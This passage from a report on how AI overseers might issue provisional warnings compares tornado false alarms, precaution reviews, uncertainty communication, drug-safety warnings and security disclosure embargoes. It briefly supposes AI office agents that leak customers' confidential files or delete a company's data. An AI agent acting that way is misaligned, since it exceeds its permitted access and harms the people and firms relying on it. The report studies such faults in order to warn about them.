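Within a month of a tornado warning, Trainor and colleagues asked residents whether they had taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have acted, with odds about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points. The researchers urged "significant caution" about this result, which they believed was the first of its kind.

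*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States with each county's false-alarm record. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Of the respondents, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to heed the next warning, although 44% said it would make them more critical. They mainly felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false.

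Several differences between the studies could explain this disagreement. False-alarm rates in the counties Lim and colleagues studied averaged almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. The rates varied so little between counties that an effect would have been hard to detect. Lim and colleagues also relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent warning. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they could not tell whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the studies did not measure.

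What people know about false alarms probably matters more. Lim's respondents thought that 39% of warnings in their area were false, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were unrelated to their own county's record. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated false alarms in their area as very rare. The National Weather Service doesn't tell residents that a warning was false, so many of them may never find out. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants, by contrast, learned the result every night. In another experiment with the same task, participants followed the aid's advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) gave farmers similar feedback in an experiment with rainfall forecasts, and the farmers also thought less of the forecasts after false alarms.

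The effort of obeying a warning may also affect whether people respond to the next one, and evacuating a town takes far more effort than sheltering for half an hour. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reported that a faulty warning system in Carnation, Washington, sounded so often that people stopped going to the evacuation site. The mayor would drive there and find that nobody else had come. However, LeClerc cites research on hurricanes showing that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

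This suggests that false alarms damage trust most when they repeatedly harm the same people and those people find out each time that the alarm was false. People may well find out when an AI warning was false, because a developer harmed by it will want everyone to know.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Tornado forecasters find out within hours whether they were right, but warnings about AI systems may take years to settle, as warnings about chemicals and medicines often do. The European Environment Agency reviewed such cases in 2013. In a chapter of that review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 examples that critics had called needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms. They concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

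The four were the American plan to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner sorted the others as follows:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
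| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation traded one risk against another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner's figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, measures how often critics' complaints of over-reaction held up. It is not a false-alarm rate, because they did not sample from all warnings. They searched for alleged over-reactions, most of which came from a handful of critical books and articles, and critics may have complained about some sound warnings and overlooked some false ones.

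Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counted as a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Anything less certain was classed as unresolved. That standard is reasonable for judging whether critics have proved their point, but it means that an unresolved case can never count against precaution. Among the cases with a clear answer about the risk, there were 4 false alarms and 28 real risks, so one in eight was a false alarm. The biology precautions of 2025 would also be classed as unresolved.

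The bigger problem for overseers is that Hansen and Tickner counted only false alarms that led to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies later found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner put the case under "unregulated alarms" because no government restricted the vaccine. For someone deciding whether to publish a preliminary finding, it is one of the most important false alarms on the list, because publicity alone caused the harm.

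Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently or count public statements as well as rules, and they publish the whole list so that others can do their own classification. The review shows convincingly that people apply the label "false alarm" too freely, since the critics' lists included acid rain, asbestos in schools and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But nobody searched for false alarms and missed warnings in the same way, so the review can't show that false alarms are rarer.

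The swine flu case shows that the response to a false alarm can do much more harm than the warning itself. In early 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an army base and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked for enough vaccine for the whole country. About 40 million people received it before the programme stopped because of reports of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, and the feared epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the minutes of the meeting show no real discussion of the idea. It is debatable whether the warning was a false alarm in this report's sense, because the virus was real and an epidemic may have been a real possibility.

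By contrast, the restrictions on irradiated food had little effect on consumers, who could get safe food in other ways. An overseer can keep C small by recommending steps that people can easily undo, such as switching off one feature for two weeks.

### Numbers and vague words

Publishing a provisional warning means admitting uncertainty, and some scientists and officials worry that this makes the public trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read that the figure was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000. Instead of that range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat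 higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

Stating the uncertainty, either as a range or in words, correctly led people to see the figure as less certain. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure was 4.52 with no statement of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 was small enough to be due to chance.

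Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments that used comparable wording. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Words alone | −0.55 | −0.21 |

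Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not reduce readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with covid statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A range again slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

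Vague wording may do worse because it reveals a problem without showing how big it is. A reader who learns that a figure "could be higher or lower" may imagine a much wider range than the true one. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but participants didn't notice that the figure was uncertain. An overseer that calls a finding "preliminary" without saying more could get either reaction.

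Unlike AI warnings, the figures in these experiments were mostly routine statistics, so nobody had to decide whether to give up a useful product. The participants also never learned whether the figures were right. LeClerc's road-salting experiments come closer to AI warnings, since his participants saw the temperature each night and lost money when they judged badly. Those who received a probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more than those who received only a temperature, and their decisions worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost can still be reasonable if the night turns out mild, unlike a flat prediction of frost.

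### Confidence scales

Organisations that issue many uncertain judgements often define their terms in advance. A scale drawn up in 2000 for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defined "very high confidence" as a probability of at least 95%, "high" as 67% to 95%, "medium" as 33% to 67%, "low" as 5% to 33%, and "very low" as less than 5%. The IPCC now separates two things that this scale combined. "Likelihood" terms give the probability of an outcome, so "likely" means at least 66%, while "confidence" describes how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

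American intelligence agencies also separate how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in the underlying sources. Their analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The directive bars analysts from stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence because readers confuse them. An overseer needs to separate them too, because it might have strong evidence that a fault is rare or weak evidence that it is common, and one word such as "moderate" can't express both how common the fault is and how strong the evidence is.

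A scale is *calibrated* if events rated 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Anyone can check this once there are enough judgements, and it is a better test of an organisation than whether its last warning was right.

However, such scales can lead readers to dismiss early warnings. In the invented case of the leaking agent, the overseer was right to warn at a probability of 30%. American intelligence analysts would call that fault "unlikely", and the IPCC's old scale would give it "low confidence". Many customers would stop reading at either label. Because the right response also depends on the stakes, printing the 30% and saying who should act on it would be clearer. Similarly, LeClerc found that advice alone did little good in decisions about salting, but participants who received both advice and a probability made fewer mistakes than those who received only the temperature.

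### Missed warnings and young institutions

Staying silent can also lower trust. Lim and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less willing to respond to future warnings. Without better science, forecasters can't reduce both errors at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for warning, which led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons, the economist who had linked false alarms to casualties, saw merit in the change. Whether it saves lives depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is, and the field studies disagree about that.

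AI overseers are also tempted to withhold warnings, because their false alarms are public and many of their missed warnings are not. People in a tornado's path know when it arrives without a warning, but if an overseer keeps quiet about a fault that later harms people, the public may never learn that it knew. An overseer that cares only about its reputation will therefore warn too rarely, at least until a leak or a lawsuit reveals what it knew. That discovery would probably do more damage than a false alarm, because the silence would look like concealment, although none of the studies above measured this.

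The weather evidence is least reliable as a guide for a young institute. The National Weather Service issues so many tornado warnings that one mistake hardly changes its record. An AI institute may issue only five warnings in its first few years. If each concerns a fault to which the institute correctly gives a 30% probability, there is a 17% chance that all five are false alarms (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). The public could not tell whether the institute had been unlucky or had judged badly. LeClerc also found that when his participants saw the less accurate forecasts first, their trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. If the same is true of institutions, early mistakes damage trust more than later ones.

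This gives a new institute some reason to start with its strongest cases, but only where waiting does little harm. It can also build a record faster by publishing probabilities for minor faults, which are more common than catastrophic ones and quicker to confirm or rule out. After 50 such judgements, readers could begin to see whether about 30% of the faults it rated as 30% likely turned out to be real.

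AI safety warnings differ from tornado warnings because a developer may profit from disputing a warning about its product, while no company profits from denying a tornado. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on hazards, whether or not the hazards were real. Warnings from the industry itself raise the opposite suspicion, that it is exaggerating, and critics have dismissed some disclosures of AI incidents as publicity. A survey about unemployment figures, conducted without such a dispute, can't show how one would affect trust. Drug regulators have more relevant experience because they warn about named products whose makers can dispute the warning, and they have sometimes had to withdraw one.

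## How drug regulators warn about harms they have not confirmed

Drugs go on sale before anyone knows all their side effects. Approval trials usually involve a few thousand people, so a harm that affects one user in 20,000 will probably first appear after approval. The regulator then has reports of the harm but no proof that the drug caused it, while perhaps millions of people are deciding whether to keep taking the drug.

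The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to communicate about drug risks mainly when a risk had raised a specific concern or led the agency to act. That changed after the painkiller rofecoxib left the market in September 2004. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) describes how worries about anti-inflammatory drugs and antidepressants forced regulators, companies and doctors to ask when patients should hear about a risk. In *Drug Safety Information* (2007), the FDA said it would publish some concerns while still investigating them, and acknowledged that there would "always be some tension" between telling people early and having solid evidence.

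### From a report to a label change

The process starts when a doctor or patient suspects that a drug caused harm and reports it. The law requires manufacturers to pass certain reports to the FDA. The reports go into large databases, such as the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System and Europe's EudraVigilance.

A single report of a suspected side effect proves very little. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) notes that most harms go unreported, that the number of people who took the drug is usually unknown, and that news coverage affects what people report. Experts can't reliably judge individual cases either. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received it attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been assigned to the placebo.

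Because the databases don't count users, regulators compare reports with other reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the harm) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it).

Suppose a drug has 2,000 reports of suspected side effects, and 40 of them (2%) mention fainting, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs. The ratio of the two percentages is 4. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed looking further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

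The ratio can change a lot even when the drug's effects don't. If a newspaper story prompts 100 more people to report that they fainted, the ratio rises from 4 to about 13. If 6,000 people instead report nausea, the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although just as many people are fainting. Staff therefore have to read the reports and look for other evidence. According to *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) counts something as a signal only if a causal link is likely enough to justify checking. This requires much less evidence than concluding that the link is real.

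In the United States, the public may learn of a possible harm before regulators have confirmed it. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risks from its database. PharmTech reported that the first list, in September 2008, named 20 drugs. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a listing means only that the agency has found a potential signal and is evaluating it. The agency doesn't suggest that doctors stop prescribing a listed drug or that patients stop taking it.

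The FDA's *July - September 2023* list gives some idea of how these signals turn out. By March 2026, 16 of its 20 entries had led to new label wording for at least some of the drugs concerned. The FDA had decided that two needed no action, and two were still open. This is a good record for unconfirmed concerns, but it covers only one quarter, and the FDA can change a label without proof that the drug caused the harm.

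If a concern seems important enough, the FDA also issues a statement explaining it. From 2007 it called many of these statements "early communications", and in 2010 it adopted a single format, the Drug Safety Communication. After issuing a statement, the FDA may order a change to the label, restrict the drug, require a new study or drop the concern.

The EMA has a more fixed timetable. Its safety committee, the PRAC, usually gives manufacturers two months to supply data and takes another 60 days to assess them. Companies learn a week before each meeting which signals the committee will discuss, and the public can usually see them in the draft agenda on the meeting's first day. The committee publishes its recommendations within a month, including those that call for no action. The EMA's *Signal management* lists the possible outcomes, from no action to urgent restrictions. Such routine publication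 is less dramatic than a special announcement, as the earlier discussion of Jeffrey suggested it might be.

### What goes into an early warning

A useful provisional warning has four parts, and an FDA statement of January 2024 contains all of them. It concerned GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, and reports that some patients taking them had thought about or attempted suicide. FDA (2024) covered the four parts as follows:

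| Part | Content of the statement |
|---|---|
| What is known | Reviews of reports, trials and observational studies had found no evidence that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts or actions |
| What is not known | There were too few cases to rule out a small risk |
| What to do now | Don't stop the drug without consulting a health professional, and tell them about new or worse depression or suicidal thoughts |
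| What comes next | A pooled analysis of trials and a study of health records, with conclusions to follow |

The statement would have been better with a date for the update, which took two years, and a figure for the "small risk". Ueda cites a pooled analysis of trials that found 33 cases of suicide, attempted suicide, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among 32,354 people taking GLP-1 drugs, or about one in 1,000. A figure like that would have given readers a sense of scale, and the experiments described earlier suggest that numbers reduce trust less than vague words do.

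The FDA's 2007 guidance also lists factors the agency considers before it publishes, including the reliability of the data, the size and seriousness of the risk, how many people take the drug, and whether anyone can prevent the harm. The list does not include the manufacturer's lost sales. The warning threshold depends on roughly the same factors.

The FDA gives companies at least 24 hours' notice before its first statement about their drug. It may ask them to check facts, but it says the judgement is its own. It also restricts what companies can say afterwards. A rival that advertises its own drug as safer because of the warning may be making a misleading claim, and so may a manufacturer that plays the warning down. If the concern turns out to be unfounded, the FDA promises an update of "comparable prominence".

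The FDA's model disclaimer is less helpful. Readers learn that the agency has not concluded that the drug causes the harm and is not advising doctors to stop prescribing it. Both points help prevent overreaction, but a patient who reads only the disclaimer still doesn't know what to do.

### Rofecoxib: a warning that came too late

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was meant to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs caused. In a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, which Bombardier and colleagues published in November 2000, it did cause fewer serious stomach complications than the older painkiller naproxen. But 20 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. (The published article counted only 17 of the 20.)

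Merck explained the results by proposing that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent about four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a trial in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking it, compared with 26 among those taking a placebo.

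The evidence was strong well before that. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) added up the trial results in the order they became available. The results available by the end of 2000 showed that people taking rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of those in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even a small fraction of that would be a very large harm, though the estimate depends on assumptions about who took which dose.

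The dispute over whether rofecoxib harmed the heart or naproxen protected it was a poor reason to delay a clear public warning, because either way a patient choosing between them had a lower risk of a heart attack with naproxen. In the arthritis trial, patients taking rofecoxib had about four more heart attacks and about five fewer serious stomach complications per 1,000 people than those taking naproxen. A patient with heart disease and one with a history of ulcers could reasonably have made opposite choices. The FDA could have given both of them these figures in early 2001 without knowing which explanation was right.

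### The pill letter of October 1995

On 18 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines wrote to doctors and pharmacists about contraceptive pills containing gestodene or desogestrel. Three studies, none yet published, suggested that these pills carried roughly twice the risk of a blood clot in the veins of older pills. The committee also made an emergency announcement to the media. Many doctors heard the news from reporters or worried patients before they read the letter.

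Most of the women heard that their pill had doubled their risk, but fewer heard that the risk had risen from about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women to about 30, and that the risk in pregnancy was about 60. Some women stopped taking the pill suddenly, against official advice. In *The public health implications of the 1995 'pill scare'* (1999), Ann Furedi linked the announcement to a jump in unintended pregnancies. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1990 but rose by about 13,600, or 9%, in 1996.

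About 1.5 million women were taking the pills. If all of them had switched smoothly to an older pill, the warning would have prevented about 225 clots a year, perhaps two to five of them fatal. Some of the rise in abortions may have had other causes, but the warning very probably did more harm than it could have prevented even if everyone had followed the advice.

Later research mostly supported the warning that the newer pills carried a higher risk, although it put the increase nearer 70% than 100%. In the warning formula, B was negative because of how the news reached people, so stronger evidence would not have helped. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, blame the relative figure and point out that the same finding could have been reported as an increase from one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000.

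Stating the absolute risk might not have been enough. A woman who has just heard that her pill is dangerous needs an alternative, and her doctor needs to know which one to prescribe before she calls. Regulators now often prepare for this. In April 2024, the EMA's committee agreed the text of a letter to doctors about new tablets of a diabetes drug, and a plan for distributing it, before the tablets were approved.

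### Varenicline: seven years under a boxed warning

Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix or Champix, helps people stop smoking. In November 2007, the FDA issued an early communication saying that it was looking into reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour. In July 2009, it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and told Pfizer to run a large trial.

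People who quit smoking often become depressed or irritable without taking any drug, so reports of these symptoms in patients taking varenicline could not show whether the drug caused them. In October 2009 Gunnell and colleagues published a study of 80,660 British patients, in which people prescribed varenicline were 1.12 times as likely to harm themselves as those prescribed nicotine products. The 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 1.88, which was evidence against a large increase in risk but did not rule out a moderate one.

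The trial appeared in April 2016. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers, half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. They counted moderate and severe psychiatric problems:

| Group | Varenicline | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
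| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Neither comparison of varenicline with placebo showed a significant increase in risk, although a small increase remained possible in people with a psychiatric history. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

Varenicline also worked best. About 22% of those taking it stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 16% using patches and 9% on placebo. If the warning led 1,000 smokers to use patches instead, about 60 fewer of them would have quit for that long. Nobody knows how many smokers the warning put off varenicline, but since smoking eventually kills about half of those who never stop, this false alarm probably did a lot of harm.

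The 2007 statement still looks reasonable, because the FDA had alarming reports and users and their families could easily watch for changes in mood. Most of the harm came from a severe warning that stayed in place for seven years while researchers designed and ran the trial. The FDA could have reduced that harm by putting the risk of continuing to smoke next to the suspected risk of the drug, with numbers for both.

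### Antidepressants and young people

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 participants. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

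Untreated depression can also lead to suicide, so a warning that discouraged treatment could cause deaths. In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with a continuation of the earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the trend among adolescents, 24% below among young adults and 15% below among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% above among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change detectably.

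Lu and colleagues had used poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because hospital records often don't say whether an injury was deliberate, but many news reports presented the poisonings as suicide attempts. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) objected in *Study findings on FDA antidepressant warnings and suicide attempts in young people: a false alarm?* that the measure misses most attempts and includes some accidents and recreational overdoses. Other national data on self-harm showed no similar rise. The absolute increase was also only about two poisonings per 100,000 adolescents, so the study's "up 22%" made a small increase sound large, as in the pill scare.

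Stephen Soumerai, who worked on the 2014 study, and his colleagues reviewed the strongest research on the boxed warnings in a 2024 *Health Affairs* article. They concluded that depression care had declined and that suicidal behaviour and deaths had increased. The case for harm is now stronger than it was in 2014, but it rests on comparisons over time in a period when much else changed in young people's lives. The fall in prescribing is well established, but the effect on suicide is still uncertain. Doctors who took the warning as a reason to leave severely depressed teenagers untreated misread it.

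### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

The recent GLP-1 case shows how regulators behave after these experiences. The EMA opened a review in July 2023, prompted by about 150 reports of possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the FDA began its own investigation that month. The number of reports alone is very little evidence that the drugs cause harm. In American government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so about 50,000 of every million people taking a harmless drug would have such thoughts in a year.

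On 2 January 2024 the FDA added the drugs to a quarterly list, noting that it was "evaluating the need for regulatory action", as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA ‘evaluating regulatory action’* reported. Nine days later it published a statement giving its preliminary view that the evidence did not support the suspicion and advising patients to keep taking the drugs. Until then, the public had only the suspicion. The FDA would have done better to publish the list entry and the statement on the same day.

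In Europe, the committee asked manufacturers for more data in November 2023 and examined two studies of health records. After a nine-month review, the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) reported that the evidence did not support a causal link.

The FDA did not finish its review until 13 January 2026. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used Sentinel, its network of insurance and medical records, to compare 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. The FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the three products that carried it, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound (FDA, 2026). The warning had been on those labels since approval because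 of reports about older weight-loss medicines, so some carried it long before the 2023 review.

Six weeks earlier, Australia's regulator, the TGA, had done the opposite, aligning the warnings on all GLP-1 drugs sold in Australia so that they gave consistent information about a potential risk. Australian Pharmacist (2025) dates the decision to 1 December and counts 72 reports of suicidal thoughts in the Australian database. *TGA issues new safety alerts for GLP-1RA class* (Koehn, 2025) reports that the TGA's own advisers had found insufficient evidence that the drugs were the cause. Both regulators had access to much the same published research. They seem to have differed over how much evidence a warning needs, and perhaps over the value of one rule for the whole class.

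Corrections also take time to spread. In March 2026, two months after the FDA asked for the warning to be removed, the agency's quarterly list still described the suicide signal as under evaluation. *Beyond efficacy*, a review of treatment with these drugs, notes that doctors and the public kept discussing the signal after research had largely dispelled it. Ueda still sees reason for some caution because trials often excluded people at high risk of suicide and medical records capture suicidal thoughts poorly.

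The same drugs are now the subject of another uncertain warning. On 9 November 2026 the FDA ordered a label change for all of them because they may increase the risk of NAION, a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that the agency's analysis of trials included only 15 probable cases and that animal data had revealed no mechanism. The first study to raise the concern found more than four times the usual risk in people with diabetes and almost eight times in people with obesity. According to Ueda, most later studies with better comparison groups found 1.2 to 1.9 times the usual risk, and some results were consistent with no increase.

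Even so, a warning seems justified, because patients can act on it without giving up the drug. The FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) describes the main symptom as sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye, which people may notice on waking. The UK's *Drug Safety Update* (2026) reports that the condition may affect up to one in 10,000 people taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy. Advice on what to do after a diagnosis is more contentious. The EMA advises stopping semaglutide, while two American societies of eye specialists have argued that stopping may expose many patients to greater harm.

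### Whether warnings change prescribing

These five famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because cases often become famous when something goes wrong. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or groups of drugs. A third of the studies were about antidepressants. Warnings about a specific drug often reduced its use substantially. Warnings aimed at one group of patients often affected others too, as with the older adults in Lu's study. When the FDA asked for closer monitoring of patients, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug and to increase monitoring only modestly and briefly.

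A broader sample suggests a smaller average effect than the older review found. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow and colleagues, 2022) used data from Australia, Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US to compare countries that had issued a warning about a drug with countries that had not. It estimated that warnings reduced use by about 6% on average. Some of the difference between the two results is probably because researchers tend to study dramatic warnings, which make more interesting papers.

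A regulator therefore can't assume that readers will do what it asks. If it says "use with more care", many will use less, and some who were never at risk will stop. A warning works best when the most likely crude response is also fairly safe. Switching from rofecoxib to another painkiller was fairly safe for most people with heart disease, but stopping the contraceptive pill without using another contraceptive was not. Stating absolute risks clearly helps readers see when the crude response is a bad idea, and doctors who are told in advance can catch some mistakes. However, the evidence for advance notice comes mostly from the 1995 pill warning, and regulators can't delay an urgent warning for long while they prepare every clinic.

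Correcting a warning quickly matters most when the warning discourages people from using something that protects them. Nine months of doubt about GLP-1 drugs probably did little harm, since patients were advised to keep taking them, but seven years of a boxed warning on a drug that helps people stop smoking could do a great deal. When regulators issue a warning, they should therefore plan the study that could justify removing it, and give that study more money and urgency when the product has large benefits.

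### What AI overseers lack

A drug regulator hears about harms because companies must report them. Overseers of AI usually have no such flow of reports, and rely mostly on their own tests, what developers choose to tell them and the news. They may also not know how many people are exposed. If 40 customers say that an office agent leaked their files, it could be leaking files in one task in 100 or one in a million, depending on how often people use it.

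Overseers could borrow the proportional reporting ratio as a partial remedy. If 2% of complaints about one agent mention leaked files and 0.5% of complaints about other agents do, that agent deserves a closer look. The same distortions would apply and might be worse. One widely shared post about a leak could produce hundreds of similar complaints in a day, and customers may never notice when an agent sends a file to the wrong place.

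Sentinel also gives the FDA a comparison group, which AI overseers rarely have. People taking GLP-1 drugs could have a high rate of self-harm because of their illness, so the agency compared them with people taking another diabetes drug. An overseer that hears of an agent deleting a company's data would likewise want to know how often other agents, or human employees, do so in similar work.

The FDA can also act on a concern without the manufacturer's agreement. It can require a new label or a trial, and it can publish a warning in its own words after giving the company a day's notice. An AI overseer usually cannot make a developer change a product, tell its customers about a risk or pay for a study. If the developer ignores the concern, publicity may be the overseer's only means of pressure. That strengthens the case for publishing, but it also gives the overseer a motive to overstate its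 certainty.

Safe alternatives may be the hardest to find. A doctor can usually name another painkiller or contraceptive with a long record of use. An overseer that has tested one AI agent often doesn't know whether its rivals are any better, and they may share the fault. Office workers who lose access to their employer's agent may paste the same confidential files into a personal chatbot account, which could be less secure. Telling customers to stop using an agent can therefore do harm in the same way as the pill letter. It would usually be safer to tell them to keep the agent but block its access to confidential folders until a stated date.

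An AI overseer with enough access to a model can test a suspected harm more directly than a drug regulator can. It can run the same task thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. A repaired model can also reach every customer within hours. Such an overseer could therefore confirm or withdraw many concerns in weeks, rather than the years it took with varenicline, and it has less excuse for leaving an old warning in place. An overseer without that access may still be responsible for explaining an uncertain risk, as a regulator is, but have almost none of a regulator's means of resolving it.

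## Telling the developer first: deadlines and embargoes in software security

An overseer that can't fix a problem in an AI system can privately report it to the developer, who can fix it. Security researchers have done the same for decades when they find a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets an attacker steal data or take over a computer. They report it to the *vendor*, the company or volunteer project that makes the software, and keep the details secret while the vendor writes a fix. This agreed period of secrecy, called an *embargo*, usually has an end date, because a vendor without a deadline may take a very long time.

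### From private report to publication

Security researchers call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It normally goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and sends the vendor a private report, with enough detail to reproduce it and a date for publication.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a fix, sometimes with the researcher's help.
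4. The vendor releases the fix, and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details, which other people can use to check the fix and look for similar flaws.
6. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher publishes anyway.

A researcher who can't get an answer from the vendor may ask a coordinator to step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to reach the vendor. The researcher can also publish without the vendor's response. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* remarks that vendors often become easier to reach after this has happened to them once or twice.

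Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. The case for doing it is that vendors were often slow to fix flaws when they had no deadline. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team then set a 90-day deadline, sometimes with a short extension. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under that deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

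If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details immediately. This rule is useful when the vendor denies that there is a problem, because a vendor can't reasonably claim both that a flaw is harmless and that everyone must keep it secret.

### How long to wait

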